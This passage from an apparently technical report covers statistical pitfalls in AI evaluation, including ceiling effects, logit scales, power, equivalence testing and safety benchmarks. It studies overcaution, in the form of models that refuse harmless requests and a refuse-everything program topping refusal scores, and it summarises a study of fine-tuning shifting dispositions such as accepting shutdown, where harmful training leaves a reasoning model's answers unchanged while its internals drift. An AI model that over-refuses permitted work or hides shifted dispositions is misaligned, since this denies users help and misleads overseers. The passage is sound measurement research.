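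The same mistake can occur when the outcome is not a test score. *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) shows that fitting a straight line to a yes-or-no outcome often produces false interactions when the outcome is much more or much less common than 50 per cent. In one example, an analysis of genetic risk, trauma and major depression, the interaction between genes and trauma was significant in the straight-line model but not in logistic regression, which works in log-odds. The same problem can arise on a benchmark where most models pass 95 per cent of items, because the pass rate, like the rate of a rare disease, is far from 50 per cent.

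Wagenmakers and colleagues consider ceiling and floor effects only one form of a deeper problem, because the same ambiguity can arise in the middle of a scale. For example, a standard model of quick decisions implies that cutting response time from 350 to 300 milliseconds takes a much larger improvement in processing than cutting it from 650 to 600. They also surveyed citations, textbooks, published articles and responses to a questionnaire, and found that experimental psychologists were generally unaware of removable interactions.

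### Why converting to logits may not be enough

Converting percentages to logits works in the one-logit example because every item there follows the same logistic curve from 0 to 1. It can fail when items follow different curves or when their curves don't run from 0 to 1.

Suppose wrong answer keys or unavoidable slips give every item an upper asymptote of 0.97. Each model's pass rate is then 0.97 times what it would otherwise be. An analyst who doesn't know this converts the pass rates to logits in the usual way.

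| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 48.5% | 92.4% |
| Score after | 70.9% | 95.3% |
| Apparent gain in logits | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| True gain in logits | 1 | 1 |

The false interaction reappears, although it is smaller than it was in percentage points. The strong model's apparent gain is half its true gain, because 95.3 per cent is much closer to the real limit of 97 than to the assumed limit of 100.

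If the analyst knows that the upper asymptote is 0.97, dividing each score by 0.97 before converting it to logits gives a gain of one logit for both models. But near the top, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the asymptote. The strong model appears to gain 1.61 logits if the analyst uses 0.96 and 0.74 if the analyst uses 0.98, while the weak model's apparent gain stays between 0.98 and 1.02. In the earlier example, checking the keys of 200 items left an uncertainty of several points about the attainable maximum, which is far too much for this correction.

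Items of mixed difficulty cause a different error. Suppose half the items have difficulty −3, half have difficulty 3, and the answer key is correct for every item. The weak model's score rises from 50.0 to 55.1 per cent and the strong model's from 74.9 to 86.5. Converting these total scores to logits gives gains of 0.20 and 0.77. The strong model seems to benefit far more because its ability is close to the difficulty of the harder items, while the weak model's ability is far from the difficulty of either half. Converting total scores works only when the items are equally difficult. Fitting an item response model to the individual responses would avoid this error and give a gain of one logit for each model, apart from random error.

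### A check in 15 languages

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this problem in real data when they compared models' mathematics performance across languages in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They translated 100 templates for school mathematics problems into 15 languages, had native speakers check the translations, and filled in each template with 20 sets of names and numbers. They tested open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One of their main findings is that the gap between languages with a lot of text on the web and languages with little is smaller for larger models.

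Larger models also score close to 100 per cent in English, so a ceiling alone could produce this finding. The published averages for one family of models, Qwen2.5, show how much the result depends on the measurement scale. The gaps in logits below are calculated from those averages.

| Parameters (billions) | English | Average of the other 14 languages | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
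| 0.5 | 38.6% | 3.0% | 35.7 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 56.0% | 17.0% | 39.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 81.5% | 50.7% | 30.8 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 92.1% | 72.3% | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 95.0% | 83.8% | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 97.4% | 88.5% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 72 | 97.5% | 90.7% | 6.8 | 1.4 |

Between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the gap falls by two thirds in percentage points but hardly changes in logits. Between 0.5 and 3 billion, it falls only slightly in percentage points but by half in logits. On the logit scale, nearly all the narrowing happens among the small models, which are far below the ceiling. However, the logit gaps for the largest models are sensitive to small changes in score. If the 72-billion-parameter model had scored 98.5 per cent in English instead of 97.5, its gap would be 1.9 logits.

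Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted a logistic model to all the individual results, allowing for differences in difficulty between templates. They measured a language's resource level as the logarithm of its number of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For a model of average size (about 7 billion parameters), a resource level one standard deviation higher raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.77. The interaction between resource level and model size is −0.265, so for a model one standard deviation larger (about 25 billion parameters), the increase is only 0.51.

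These estimates are already in log-odds, but about 25 per cent of the combinations of model and language had scores above 90 per cent. If scores level off slightly below 100 per cent, the estimates could still exaggerate the interaction, so the researchers repeated the analysis without the highest scores.

| Data used | Models | Cells above 90% | Resource × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | 46 | 171 | −0.265 |
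| Only cells at or below 90% | 45 | 0 | −0.245 |
| Only models below 95% in English | 29 | 12 | −0.205 |
| Only models below 90% in English | 20 | 0 | −0.188 |

The interaction weakens by 29 per cent, from −0.265 to −0.188, but doesn't disappear. Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter to a third of the original estimate to the ceiling and consider the rest a real effect.

They give less weight to the second row because whether it includes a result depends on the measured pass rate. Suppose a large model's true pass rate in English is 92 per cent. Its English result stays in the analysis only if chance lowers the measured rate to 90 or below, while its results in harder languages stay in regardless. For large models, this makes the gap between languages look smaller than it is, which is the pattern the check is meant to test.

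Selecting whole models by their English scores keeps all of a model's languages together, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because a large model can then enter the analysis only if it is unusually bad at English. Only two of the 20 remaining models have more than 13 billion parameters. One of them, Apertus-70B, scored 22.7 per cent in English, where the researchers predicted about 75, and averaged 58.5 per cent in the other languages. English has the most web text, so a large model that does worse in English than in other languages pushes the estimate towards a negative interaction. Some of the remaining −0.188 may come from Apertus-70B, and it would help to see the estimate without that model.

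Removing the high scores also changed which models were in the comparison, so it only roughly separates the ceiling effect from the genuine effect. Harder problems would be a better check, because the strongest models could then stay in the analysis. Removing high scores is even less informative about whether step-by-step reasoning narrows the gap. Only three of the remaining models had results both with and without reasoning, compared with 11 in the full data, so the researchers don't interpret those estimates.

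### Is the logit scale the right one?

So far, a gain of one logit has counted as the same improvement wherever it occurs. One could object that this is only a convention. Let w be e^θ and v be e^b. The Rasch model then becomes

P = w / (w + v)

This gives exactly the same probabilities as before, so no set of responses could show that θ measures ability better than w. But the instruction raises w from 1 to 2.7 for the weak model and from 20.1 to 54.6 for the strong one, so the strong model gains 20 times as much on this scale.

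Embretson's argument for trait scores requires them to have equal intervals, so that one unit means the same amount everywhere on the scale. She points out that total scores don't meet this requirement under item response theory. Domingue and colleagues agree about total scores but add that scores from latent-variable models don't necessarily have equal intervals either, and that in many cases there is no strong evidence that they do.

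The best argument for using logits is that they make the model simple. Under the Rasch model, one logit of ability has the same effect on the log-odds of a correct answer for every item, and analysts can check this against the data. If it holds, logits are a convenient scale for testing whether two effects are additive. But this doesn't show that one logit is the same amount of mathematical ability at both ends of the scale, and it is not clear what evidence could. Researchers who claim that an intervention "helps weak and strong models equally" should therefore state the units.

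### When percentage points are the right quantity

Sometimes nobody needs to know about the latent trait. Rohrer and Arslan give an invented example in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, in which a company runs a mentoring programme to stop employees from quitting. Mentoring reduces the share of remote workers who quit from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent, and the share of on-site workers from 46.0 to 32.1 per cent. The reduction is larger for remote workers in logits (1.46 against 0.59) and in relative terms (76 per cent against 30), but larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4).

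If the company wants to prevent as many resignations as possible and can't afford to mentor everyone, it should mentor the on-site workers. The percentage points directly measure what it wants to know. But if the on-site workers were quitting so often only because of a pandemic, the present percentages will no longer apply when the pandemic ends. Rohrer and Arslan argue that the effect on the latent tendency to quit is a better guide in that case.

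The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose the weak and strong models each answer 10,000 questions a day, all similar to the items of difficulty 0. The new instruction gives the weak model's users about 2,310 more correct answers a day and the strong model's users about 290 more. If the developer can add the instruction to only one model, and every correct answer is worth the same, it should choose the weak one, even though both models improved by one logit.

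Percentage points are only useful if they describe the outcome that people care about. Suppose each question is instead one step of a 20-step task, which fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, the strong model's success rate on the whole task rises from 38 to 70 per cent, while the weak model's rises from almost zero to 0.2 per cent. The strong model now gains far more percentage points than the weak one. Its gain of 2.9 points looked unimportant because the test scored each step separately.

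An effect measured in percentage points also doesn't carry over to a different set of questions. If users start asking harder questions, of difficulty 4, the strong model will benefit more from the instruction, as in the earlier table. The developer needs estimates of ability and difficulty to predict this change.

Rohrer and Arslan note that psychologists may tend to interpret the interaction on the latent scale, while sociologists and economists generally prefer probabilities. They recommend stating the choice of scale, giving reasons for it and reporting the results on every scale that could be justified. For an AI evaluation, this takes little extra work. If developers publish each model's score with and without the intervention, along with the number of items, readers can calculate the gain in points, the fall in failures and an approximate gain in logits. They can't do this if the report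 says only that the effect "shrinks with scale".

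## Does a null result near the ceiling show that an effect or a trait is absent?

A developer retrains a model and wants to know whether it has improved at mathematics. On 1,000 easy Rasch items, all of difficulty 0, the old version gets 982 right and the new version gets 984. The developer reports that the retraining had no effect because the difference is far from statistically significant, but the test would probably have missed even a useful improvement.

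A ceiling can also make a trait seem to be missing. If every system scores about the same, or if the scores don't correlate with anything else, researchers may conclude that the systems don't differ on the trait, or that it doesn't exist. The problem here is too little variation among many systems, whereas the developer had too little power to detect a difference between two versions.

### How many items it takes to detect half a logit

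Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, while accepting a false positive 5 per cent of the time. If two models take Rasch items of equal difficulty, each model needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / (D² × I)

items. D is the difference in ability that the test should detect, and I is the information from one item, P(1 − P), at the average of the two abilities. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate and the 0.84 sets the power. The table uses a difference of half a logit and items of difficulty 0.

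| Abilities compared | Gap in expected score (points) | Items needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 12.2 | 255 |
| 2 and 2.5 | 4.3 | 730 |
| 3 and 3.5 | 1.8 | 1,750 |
| 4 and 4.5 | 0.7 | 4,500 |
| 5 and 5.5 | 0.3 | 12,100 |

Detecting the same improvement takes about 18 times as many items at an average ability of 4.25 as at 0.25. The developer's old version has an ability of about 4, so with 1,000 items per version, the chance of detecting an improvement of half a logit is only about 26 per cent. Yet that improvement would eliminate about 39 per cent of the model's failures, which users might well notice. The developer would have had about the same chance of detecting it with 60 items of difficulty 4 per version.

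The developer has to choose the effect size before calculating power. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, declines to use power at the observed effect to argue that a ranking is true or false, a practice that earlier statisticians had criticized as a misuse. The p-value already determines the power at the observed effect, so calculating it adds no information. A result at the 5 per cent threshold always has about 50 per cent power at the observed effect, however large the test was.

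It is more useful to report the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that a test would detect with the chosen power. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a paper about AI agents whose tools fail silently, does this for six control comparisons. The observed differences were at most 2.6 percentage points, but the minimum detectable effects were 17 to 23 points, so the paper does not interpret the null results as equivalence. After the data are collected, however, a confidence interval is more informative. One of these comparisons found no difference, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.3 to 5.3 points. That interval excludes differences larger than 5.3 points, even though the minimum detectable effect was 17.

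### What changes if both models take the same items

The calculation above treats the two models' results as independent. If both models take the same items, analysts can compare them item by item, as with the two leaders earlier, and the number of items needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²

where d is the share of items on which the results disagree and g is the gap in pass rates. Models with abilities of 4 and 4.5 that fail independently disagree on 2.9 per cent of the easy items, so they still need about 4,500. If they disagreed on only 1.4 per cent, with the same gap, about 2,300 would be enough.

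Pairing two models' results by item reduces the number of items needed only if the models tend to fail the same items. This happens when some items are harder than others, or when the models share quirks, as two versions of one model probably do. On Rasch items of equal difficulty, pairing has no such benefit. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

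Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) prove in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that dropping the items on which both models agree widens the gap between their scores but leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. If 20 of 1,000 items favour the old version of a model and 10 favour the new one, the ratio is (20 − 10)/√30, or 1.8, with or without the other 970.

Averaging over several runs can also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in models' answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, and that averaging reduces it. Near a ceiling, averaging helps only if the model fails different items in different runs.

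### How a narrow spread hides a correlation

Suppose researchers want to know whether mathematical ability predicts how well models do at some job. They give 20 models a mathematics test and correlate the ability estimates with job performance. Errors in the estimates weaken the correlation, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the job measure)

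Reliability is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between the models:

reliability = variance of true abilities / (variance of true abilities + error variance)

A test's reliability therefore depends on which models take it. If the models are nearly equal, most of the variation in their estimated trait levels is error, even if the test measures each model fairly precisely. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.6 and a perfect measure of job performance.

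| Standard deviation of true abilities (logits) | Standard error of each estimate (logits) | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The last row uses the standard error of the 100 easy items at an ability of 4. A ceiling thus reduces reliability by increasing the error, and reliability is often even lower on leaderboards because the leading models are close together.

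A study needs about 22 models to detect a correlation of 0.57 with 80 per cent power, and about 70 to detect one of 0.33. If researchers observe 0.33 with 20 models, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.13 to 0.67, so the result isn't significant but is compatible with a strong relationship. They can correct the bias from attenuation by dividing by the square root of the reliability, which turns 0.33 back into 0.6. But this also stretches the interval, which then runs from −0.24 to an impossible 1.23, so they still can't tell whether the relationship is strong or absent.

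The true correlation can fall as well. If it is 0.6 among models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, it may be only about 0.24 in a group selected to have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The weaker correlation is real within the selected group, but it does not show that mathematical ability has little to do with the job in general.

The same arithmetic can hide a trait from a factor analysis, a method that infers traits from tests whose scores rise and fall together. If two tests measure traits that correlate at 0.6, their scores correlate at 0.54 when each test has a reliability of 0.9, but at only 0.18 when each has a reliability of 0.3. With 20 models, two unrelated tests would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.18 about 45 per cent of the time. An item that every model passes can't contribute to a factor.

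Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows how much the choice of systems matters. Language models scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, differences between systems made up 4.5 per cent of the variance in scores. Among ten leading models, also with three configurations each, the share was 2.8 per cent. The share fell from 16.6 to 1.9 per cent on a set of questions chosen to separate systems, but only from 19.2 to 15.7 per cent on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended questions.

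Researchers should therefore report the reliability of both measures next to any correlation. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) similarly compares language models' scores at predicting brain recordings with how well the recordings agree with each other, for example between runs or between people. Without that comparison, researchers couldn't rule out that a low score was due to unreliable recordings.

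### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equal. To support a claim that they are, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, called the margin, and assume that the true difference is at least that large, rather than zero, until the data show otherwise. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof.

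The usual way to test for equivalence is to run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. A test with too few items gives a wide interval and will usually fail to show equivalence, whereas in an ordinary significance test a small sample makes it easier to report "no difference".

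However, two models can easily pass an equivalence test near a ceiling if the margin is in percentage points. Models A and B from the beginning of this report have abilities of 6 and 4. If each takes 1,000 easy items and gets its expected score, the 90 per cent interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 2.3 points. This is within a margin of 3 points, so the scores count as equivalent although the abilities differ by two logits. If the claim is about ability, the margin must be in logits. To have 80 per cent power to show that two equally able models are within half a logit of each other, a test needs about 275 items per model in the middle of the scale and about 3,900 at an ability of 4.

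The margin also needs a justification. The translation paper uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this is about a fifth of the standard deviation of scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. Both benchmarks are reasonable, but they describe how much scores vary and don't show how much a difference matters to a reader of the translation.

Many claims of equivalence don't state a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that compressing a model had not noticeably reduced its quality, and found that none stated a margin in advance. Singh also found 145 comparisons in public data where the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of them, the two models had passed different items.

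In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 school mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7 per cent of them. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points with 80 per cent power would take 2,730 items. The formula is too optimistic, because it allows for the estimate straying towards only one end of the margin. When the versions are truly equal, 2,730 items give about 60 per cent power, and reaching 80 per cent takes about 3,800 items.

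A difference can be both detectable and negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, well within its equivalence margin of 10. The paper sensibly reports equivalence only for the 12 models that were not at the floor, since a floor can hide a difference just as a ceiling can.

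### Positive controls

Researchers use a positive control, a comparison with a known difference, to check that their test can detect a difference. Without one, they may not notice that the test is insensitive. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) tested whether the format of a written theory affects the programs that language models build from it, and reported a null result. The paper says its checks ruled out two possible measurement faults but, without a positive control, can't show that the study was sensitive enough to find an effect.

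The control should be about as large as the smallest effect that matters. A model of ability 1 scores 73.1 per cent on the easy items and a model of ability 4 scores 98.2, so almost any test would distinguish them, but that doesn't show that the test could detect a difference of half a logit. The direction of the control matters too, because a three-logit improvement from ability 4 would raise the score by only 1.7 percentage points. A control that shows the test can detect large losses therefore doesn't show that it can detect large gains.

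*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the prediction error, or loss, of language models that route text differently among specialized sub-networks. With a margin of 0.02, 5 of the 10 pairs of models were equivalent, and with a margin of 0.03, all 10 were. A control model with a different type of router had a loss 0.033 lower, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.025 to 0.041, so the measurement could detect a difference close to the 0.03 margin. The paper also reports equivalence at a margin of 0.05, but that result is much less informative because even the control would pass.

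*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a weaker model as a control. On 635 rules, one configuration of GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within 5 points, but the best configuration of GPT-4.1 was equivalent only within 12. The paper argues from this that the GPT-5.3-chat result reflects real parity "rather than low power", but low power was never a likely explanation because it makes equivalence harder to show. The GPT-4.1 result is good evidence against a more serious concern, that the test was too insensitive to detect differences between models.

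*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) examined whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, changes dispositions such as accepting shutdown or declining unnecessary resources. As controls, Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same model to see how large a difference chance alone could produce, then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, raising the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. When the test found no change, Kaplan reported how large a change it could have missed.

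One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons before it answers. Even when three quarters of its training examples contained harmful advice, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. But measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, and so did its answers when Kaplan switched off the reasoning. Asking more questions with the reasoning on would mainly have measured the unchanged answers more precisely. The answers did change with the reasoning on when 90 per cent of the advice was harmful, so the questions could detect a change in that setting, but apparently only after very strong training.

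### Judges that score near-perfect answers

Ceilings also affect tests of the judges themselves. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, studied how nine ways of prompting a judge affect its scores. Four language models produced more than a million scores, from 1 to 5, for texts in 27 languages. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, which kept text quality constant but left little room for higher scores. Average scores exceeded 4.5 on question answering and on the translations that used references, so a prompt that made a judge more lenient could hardly raise them.

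Mehrabi and colleagues then had some of the judges score real system outputs from AfroBench, a benchmark of African languages. The table combines translation and summarization for the three judges that scored both kinds of text.

| Judge | Mean, references | Mean, real outputs | Standard deviation, references | Standard deviation, real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 | 3.68 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
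| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.42 | 3.35 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.31 | 3.32 | 0.72 | 1.18 |

The scores fell and spread out, so the judges could use more of the scale. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the compression came from the choice of texts, which seems right for these tasks. But the comparison doesn't include question answering, where the ceiling was also strong. A wider spread also doesn't show that prompting strategies have larger effects on real outputs, which would require comparing the strategies on those outputs.

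Some differences between prompts were still visible despite the ceiling. With the plainest prompt, the judge Gemma 3 gave the reference answers to questions an average score of only 2.29, although its scores with other prompts were in the same range as the other judges'. Near-perfect texts work well for finding prompts that make a judge too harsh, but they are poorly suited to showing which prompt best separates good answers from slightly better ones.

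Agreement between judges is also hard to interpret near the ceiling. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, fell towards zero on the references despite high raw agreement. Suppose two judges each give 95 per cent of answers a 5 and the rest a 4, and they agree on 92 per cent of the answers. Chance alone would produce 90.5 per cent agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. If each judge had split their scores evenly between 4 and 5, the same 92 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. Mehrabi and colleagues attribute the low values to the skewed scores rather than real disagreement. But the high raw agreement doesn't show that the judges can recognize a worse answer.

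### The smallest difference a judged benchmark can show

Anand estimated how far apart two systems' average scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise. On a scale from 0 to 5, with one judge and each benchmark's usual number of questions, the minimum detectable difference was between 0.41 and 1.24 points. The median of 60 improvements claimed in published papers was 0.28 points. All 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than that benchmark's minimum of 0.54.

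Adding questions reduces only part of the error, because some of it comes from judges favouring different systems. That part stays the same however many questions one judge scores. Even with unlimited questions, the minimum would be between 0.40 and 1.09 points. Using several judges lowers it further. Asking which of two answers is better can also lower it, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often in this format, so researchers need to run each comparison in both orders.

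Anand's formula is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. It does not account for power, so a true difference of exactly that size would be significant only about half the time. For 80 per cent power, the range becomes 0.59 to 1.77 points, which makes the published improvements look even smaller by comparison.

The improvements may still have been real despite these figures. The figures include disagreement between judges, so they apply to claims that are meant to hold for other judges as well. A paper that claims only a higher score from one particular judge needs less evidence. The nine judges also included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, which increased the disagreement. Still, a nonsignificant difference of 0.2 points on such a benchmark is very weak evidence about whether one system is better.

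### Choosing items after seeing the results

Researchers who look for harder items after a null result on an easy test can create a false effect by the way they choose those items. Suppose an old model and a new model are equally able, and each passes a random 90 per cent of 1,000 equally difficult items. A researcher takes the 100 items that the old model failed, calls them the hard subset, and gives them to the new model. The new model passes about 90 of them, so the score seems to rise from 0 to 90 per cent, but the old model would also have passed about 90 on a second attempt.

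If some items are harder than others, the false improvement is smaller but doesn't disappear. Conversely, someone can make two unequal models look equivalent by trying several sets of items and reporting the one with the smallest difference.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing items using other models, or a separate run of the same models, before looking at the comparison of interest. Kaplan ran a preliminary study of seven dispositions, picked the two that had changed most clearly, then wrote new questions for both and based the final results only on those. Anand selected questions that separated systems well, using a judge that was not used in the main study. To check that this property was stable, Anand ranked the questions by how well they separated one random half of the systems, then did the same with the other half. The two rankings typically had a correlation of 0.76.

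### One null result and three verdicts

We can now work through the developer's null result.

1. **State the smallest effect that matters.** The developer chooses half a logit, which would eliminate about 39 per cent of the model's failures.
2. **Calculate whether the test could show it.** The 1,000 easy items have only 26 per cent power, so a null result was likely either way.
3. **Report the effect in logits with its interval.** The new version is ahead by 0.12 logits, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.56 to 0.80.
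4. **Run an equivalence test.** The 90 per cent interval runs from −0.45 to 0.69 logits, which extends beyond half a logit, so the test doesn't show equivalence. In percentage points, the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.1, which would have passed with a margin of 2 points.
5. **Add a positive control.** An earlier version of the model is half a logit weaker, according to previous measurements on other items. It gets 971 easy items right, 11 fewer than the old version. This difference isn't significant, so the test failed to detect a difference of the size that matters.
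6. **Repeat on harder items that measure the same trait.** The developer uses items of difficulty 4, chosen from other models' results. The control should again be about half a logit behind, and if it isn't, the new items may measure something else.

After the first five steps, the verdict is undecided. The table shows three possible results of the sixth.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
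| Harder items per version | 500 | 500 | 60 |
| Old version correct | 250 | 250 | 30 |
| New version correct | 255 | 325 | 34 |
| Control correct | 189 | 189 | 23 |
| New version's lead (logits) | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 90 per cent interval | −0.17 to 0.25 | 0.41 to 0.83 | −0.34 to 0.87 |
| 95 per cent interval | −0.21 to 0.29 | 0.37 to 0.87 | −0.45 to 0.99 |
| Difference from control detected | Yes | Yes | No |
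| Verdict | Absent or negligible | Present | Undecided |

With 255 correct answers out of 500, the effect is **absent or negligible**, because the whole 90 per cent interval is within half a logit of zero and the same items detected the control. The retraining may have had a small effect, perhaps a quarter of a logit, but the developer had decided beforehand that an effect of that size wouldn't matter.

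With 325 correct answers, the 95 per cent interval excludes zero, so the retraining did improve the model. The improvement is likely, but not certain, to be large enough to matter, because the interval includes values below half a logit. The easy test is consistent with this result, since its interval also included 0.62.

The result is undecided with only 60 harder items, because the interval includes zero, a useful improvement and a slight decline. The test didn't detect the control either. The developer needs roughly 200 more items for about 80 per cent power, both to detect a difference of half a logit and to show equivalence if the two versions are equal.

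Undecided results are common. About 71 per cent of Singh's 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

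## What does a top score show in safety testing?

A top score is good news on some safety tests and bad news on others. Developers hope for a top score on tests of disposition, which measure what a system tends to do, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. Tests of dangerous capability measure what a system can do, such as whether it can solve laboratory problems in virology. A low score on these tests is reassuring because it suggests that the system couldn't give much help to someone planning an attack, but a top score provides no such reassurance.

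Both kinds of test are meant to support claims about untested situations. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities and propensities, or behavioural tendencies, are stable features of a system that concern what it would do under various conditions, and that people often confuse them with observed performance. A glass is fragile even if nobody has dropped it. Similarly, a system that has never misbehaved in a test may still misbehave under conditions the test left out.

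### Three traits behind eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 language models. To look for the traits behind the benchmarks, they took the 134 models with complete results, estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, and ran a factor analysis on the estimates. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent.

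| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a moderate one with contextual harm (0.65).

The names and exact number of the factors are tentative. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, yet it groups with a test of truthfulness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks scored by string matching, while language models judge all four benchmarks in the refusal group. Some of the grouping may therefore come from the scoring methods rather than the models' dispositions.

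The most important result for interpreting top scores is that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes an item by answering it. Ability on this benchmark had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, where a model passes by refusing.

### Why a perfect refusal score can be a bad sign

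A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would get a perfect score on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a system refuses harmful requests, and zero on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether it answers harmless ones. Its average over the three would be 67 per cent. A system that refuses 60 per cent of the harmful requests and answers 75 per cent of the harmless ones would average 65 per cent.

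Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging makes the three benchmarks consistent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 25 well-chosen items then reproduced the models' ranking by average score with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79 without the reversal. But the reversed average measures strictness, not safety, so a program that refuses everything would get the highest possible score.

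Despite the correlation, a system can get better at refusing harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Suppose a system refuses a request with probability σ(h − t), where h is the harmfulness it detects and t is its threshold for refusing. At first, h is 3 for harmful requests and −3 for harmless ones, and t is 0. The developer can either lower the threshold to −2 or train the system to detect harm better, so that h rises to 5 for harmful requests.

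| System | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Lower threshold | 99.3% | 26.9% |
| Better detection of harm | 99.3% | 4.7% |

Both changes raise the refusal score to 99.3 per cent, so a test with only harmful requests can't distinguish them. The harmless requests show that only one was a real improvement.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 illustrate why developers should report both rates. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the model's published evaluations, considers the test of harmful requests saturated at 99.78 per cent and calls the refusal rate on harmless requests "the real test". That rate was 0.23 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. The commentary still finds it acceptable because the refusals were limited to potentially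 sensitive topics. The increase over Sonnet 4.5 is only 0.18 percentage points, but it is 1.5 logits, and the test of harmless requests is also close to its ceiling.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting capability, behavioural robustness and governance separately instead of combining them into one safety score. The benchmark results support splitting "behavioural safety" into separate scores too, because it combines traits where one can improve as another worsens.

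### Traits whose best level is in the middle

More mathematical ability never makes a correct answer less likely under the models used so far. But a system can be too strict or too lenient, too cautious or too reckless. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give each item an "ideal band", with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and model the probability of success as

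P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The first logistic curve lowers the probability when the trait level is too low, and the second lowers it when the level is too high. The constant A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. The method also makes the curves steeper when the band is narrow, to keep the probability close to one half at the limits. The table shows the result for a band from −2 to 2, with a discrimination of 1 before that adjustment.

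| Trait level θ | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| −3 | 17% |
| −2 | 54% |
| 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 17% |

In one example, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A system that is too risk-averse takes the certain $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

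If every item has this band, a system at −2 and one at 2 would get the same score for opposite reasons. Testers need items with different bands to tell the two systems apart.

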